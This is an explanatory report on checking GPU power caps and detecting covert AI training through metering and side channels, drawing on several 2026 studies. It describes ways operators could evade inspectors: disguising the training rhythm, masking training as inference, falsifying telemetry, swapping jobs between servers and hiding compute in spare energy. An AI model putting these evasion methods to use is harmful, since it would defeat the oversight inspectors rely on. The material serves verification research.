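A trusted meter on every feed is enough to check a limit on the total power of a site or rack, because it measures the quantity that the rule limits. A cap on each GPU is harder to check. Inspectors who have counted the GPUs can calculate the most power the site should draw, and a higher reading means that someone has broken the rule. A lower reading doesn't prove that every GPU is within its cap, because some may be idle while others exceed it.

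### Recognising training from its power use

If the cap applies only to training, inspectors must also find out which machines are training. Power readings can help, because during large training runs the GPUs switch about once a second from computing at high power to exchanging results at lower power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a whole facility. With at least two readings a second, the meter detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute observations, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

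The team then simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one worked: varying the work in each step by an extreme amount. In its strongest form, this hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of runs. In small-scale tests, the method also required 93% to 267% more compute to train a model to the same standard. A 200 W cap on an H100 makes pre-training take about three times as long, so hiding a run could slow it about as much as obeying a strict cap.

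These results come from a model of a data center, and other loads with a similar cycle also set off the detector. A cap might make detection harder by lowering the peaks in power, and the energy stores in NVIDIA's GB300 power supplies would probably do the same. But a cap that slows training also slows the rhythm of its power use, so a sudden speed-up could mean that the operator has lifted the cap. Nobody seems to have tested this, and an operator could disguise the change by altering the size of each training step.

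Measurements closer to the chip contain more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp used a current probe to take ten million readings a second from one H200. With five seconds of data, they could separate training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, and a detector trained to resist such disguises caught at least 99% of the training for three of them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses similar H200 recordings, including some with training hidden inside declared inference.

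The GPU's own counters did worse against disguised workloads. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) covers 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised. Kimpson and colleagues report that their method was 98.2% accurate overall but only 43% to 87% accurate on the hardest disguised jobs. They also say an operator could falsify the counters.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier study, judged that it would probably be difficult to classify chips' workloads from their power use if a well-resourced state were trying to deceive the inspectors. It suggested that temporary access to the operator's code would help by giving inspectors correctly labelled examples to compare with. The newer experiments are encouraging, but none tested a large cluster whose operator was trying to cheat.

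### Why low power doesn't prove little computing

If the draw of 1,000 H100s falls from 700 kW to 400 kW, an inspector can't tell from a meter whether the operator capped them all, which keeps 82% of the pre-training speed, or switched off 429 of them, which keeps 57%. The chips may also be doing hardly any arithmetic, because a GPU that is waiting for data still draws a lot of power. Enskat and Wiesner trained small models on an A100 with 1 example at a time and then with 128. Useful arithmetic rose about 70-fold, from 0.4% to 28.1% of the chip's rated speed, while power rose only from 189 W to 307 W.

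For the compute-bound work typical of large training runs, power follows the rate of arithmetic more closely. Enskat and Wiesner could predict power to within about 1% when they knew the GPU model, the number format and the batch size. When they knew only the GPU model, the error was 3.5% to 13.7%. Each GPU model also needed its own calibration, since an extra percentage point of rated speed added 4.5 W on the A100 but 1.2 W on AMD's MI210. These runs used the GPUs' default power limits, so an inspector would have to repeat the calibration for each cap.

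This makes a site with both old and new chips hard to judge from one meter, since the newer chips do far more work per watt. Separate meters for each type of server would help, but Baker and colleagues point out that an operator could still hide work by running jobs on different servers than it declares. Suppose server 1 can do 100 units of job A or 200 units of job B in a given time, and server 2 can do 200 units of A or 100 of B. The operator declares that server 1 did 100 units of A and server 2 did 100 units of B, but it actually swaps the jobs, completes 200 units of each, and keeps half of the results secret. Baker and colleagues propose requiring operators to assign jobs to the servers that run them efficiently.

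Inspectors would need to confirm a declared cap before they could trust one of Baker and colleagues' methods, which is to count the hours for which chips are active and check that the declared work would have filled them. If an operator declares that its H100s run at 400 W but runs them at 700 W, the declared training finishes early and leaves about 18% of the hours for other work.

Data-center GPUs also run scientific simulations and graphics, which complicates the count further. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could move such work to other kinds of chip, or do the same task with a neural network that inspectors know how to check. Otherwise inspectors would have to examine the code or develop a separate test for each kind of program, since the operator could have trained a model during any hours they can't explain.

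Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much work an operator could hide from a perfect meter. They split the energy used in a given period into three parts:

E = r_d · C_d + r_h · C_h + E₀

C_d is the number of declared operations and C_h the number of hidden ones. Each r is the energy per operation, and E₀ is the energy used for everything else. The meter measures only the total, E. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. An inspector has to accept any total that the declared work alone could produce, so a cheating operator does the declared work with as little energy as possible and uses the spare energy for hidden work.

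Suppose the declared work could legitimately use between 0.8 and 1.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and hidden work uses 0.4. An operator that does the declared work at 0.8 uses 0.4 picojoules less per operation than the upper figure, enough for one hidden operation. The site could then do twice the declared amount of computing without raising suspicion, if its chips have enough spare time.

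Kimpson and colleagues found that hidden work on A100s could be at most 1.16 times what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format, such as 8-bit integers. The operator may not be able to reach this upper bound, but a schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work hid at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity. The upper bound fell to 0.059 when inspectors had extra powers, such as rerunning the declared work at a known clock speed and voltage.

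At their rated speed, the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If the A100 result carried over to them, about 1.8 × 10²⁶ of those operations could go undetected even with a perfect power meter and the strictest checks. That is more than the 10²⁶ FLOP training run that the cap was meant to slow.
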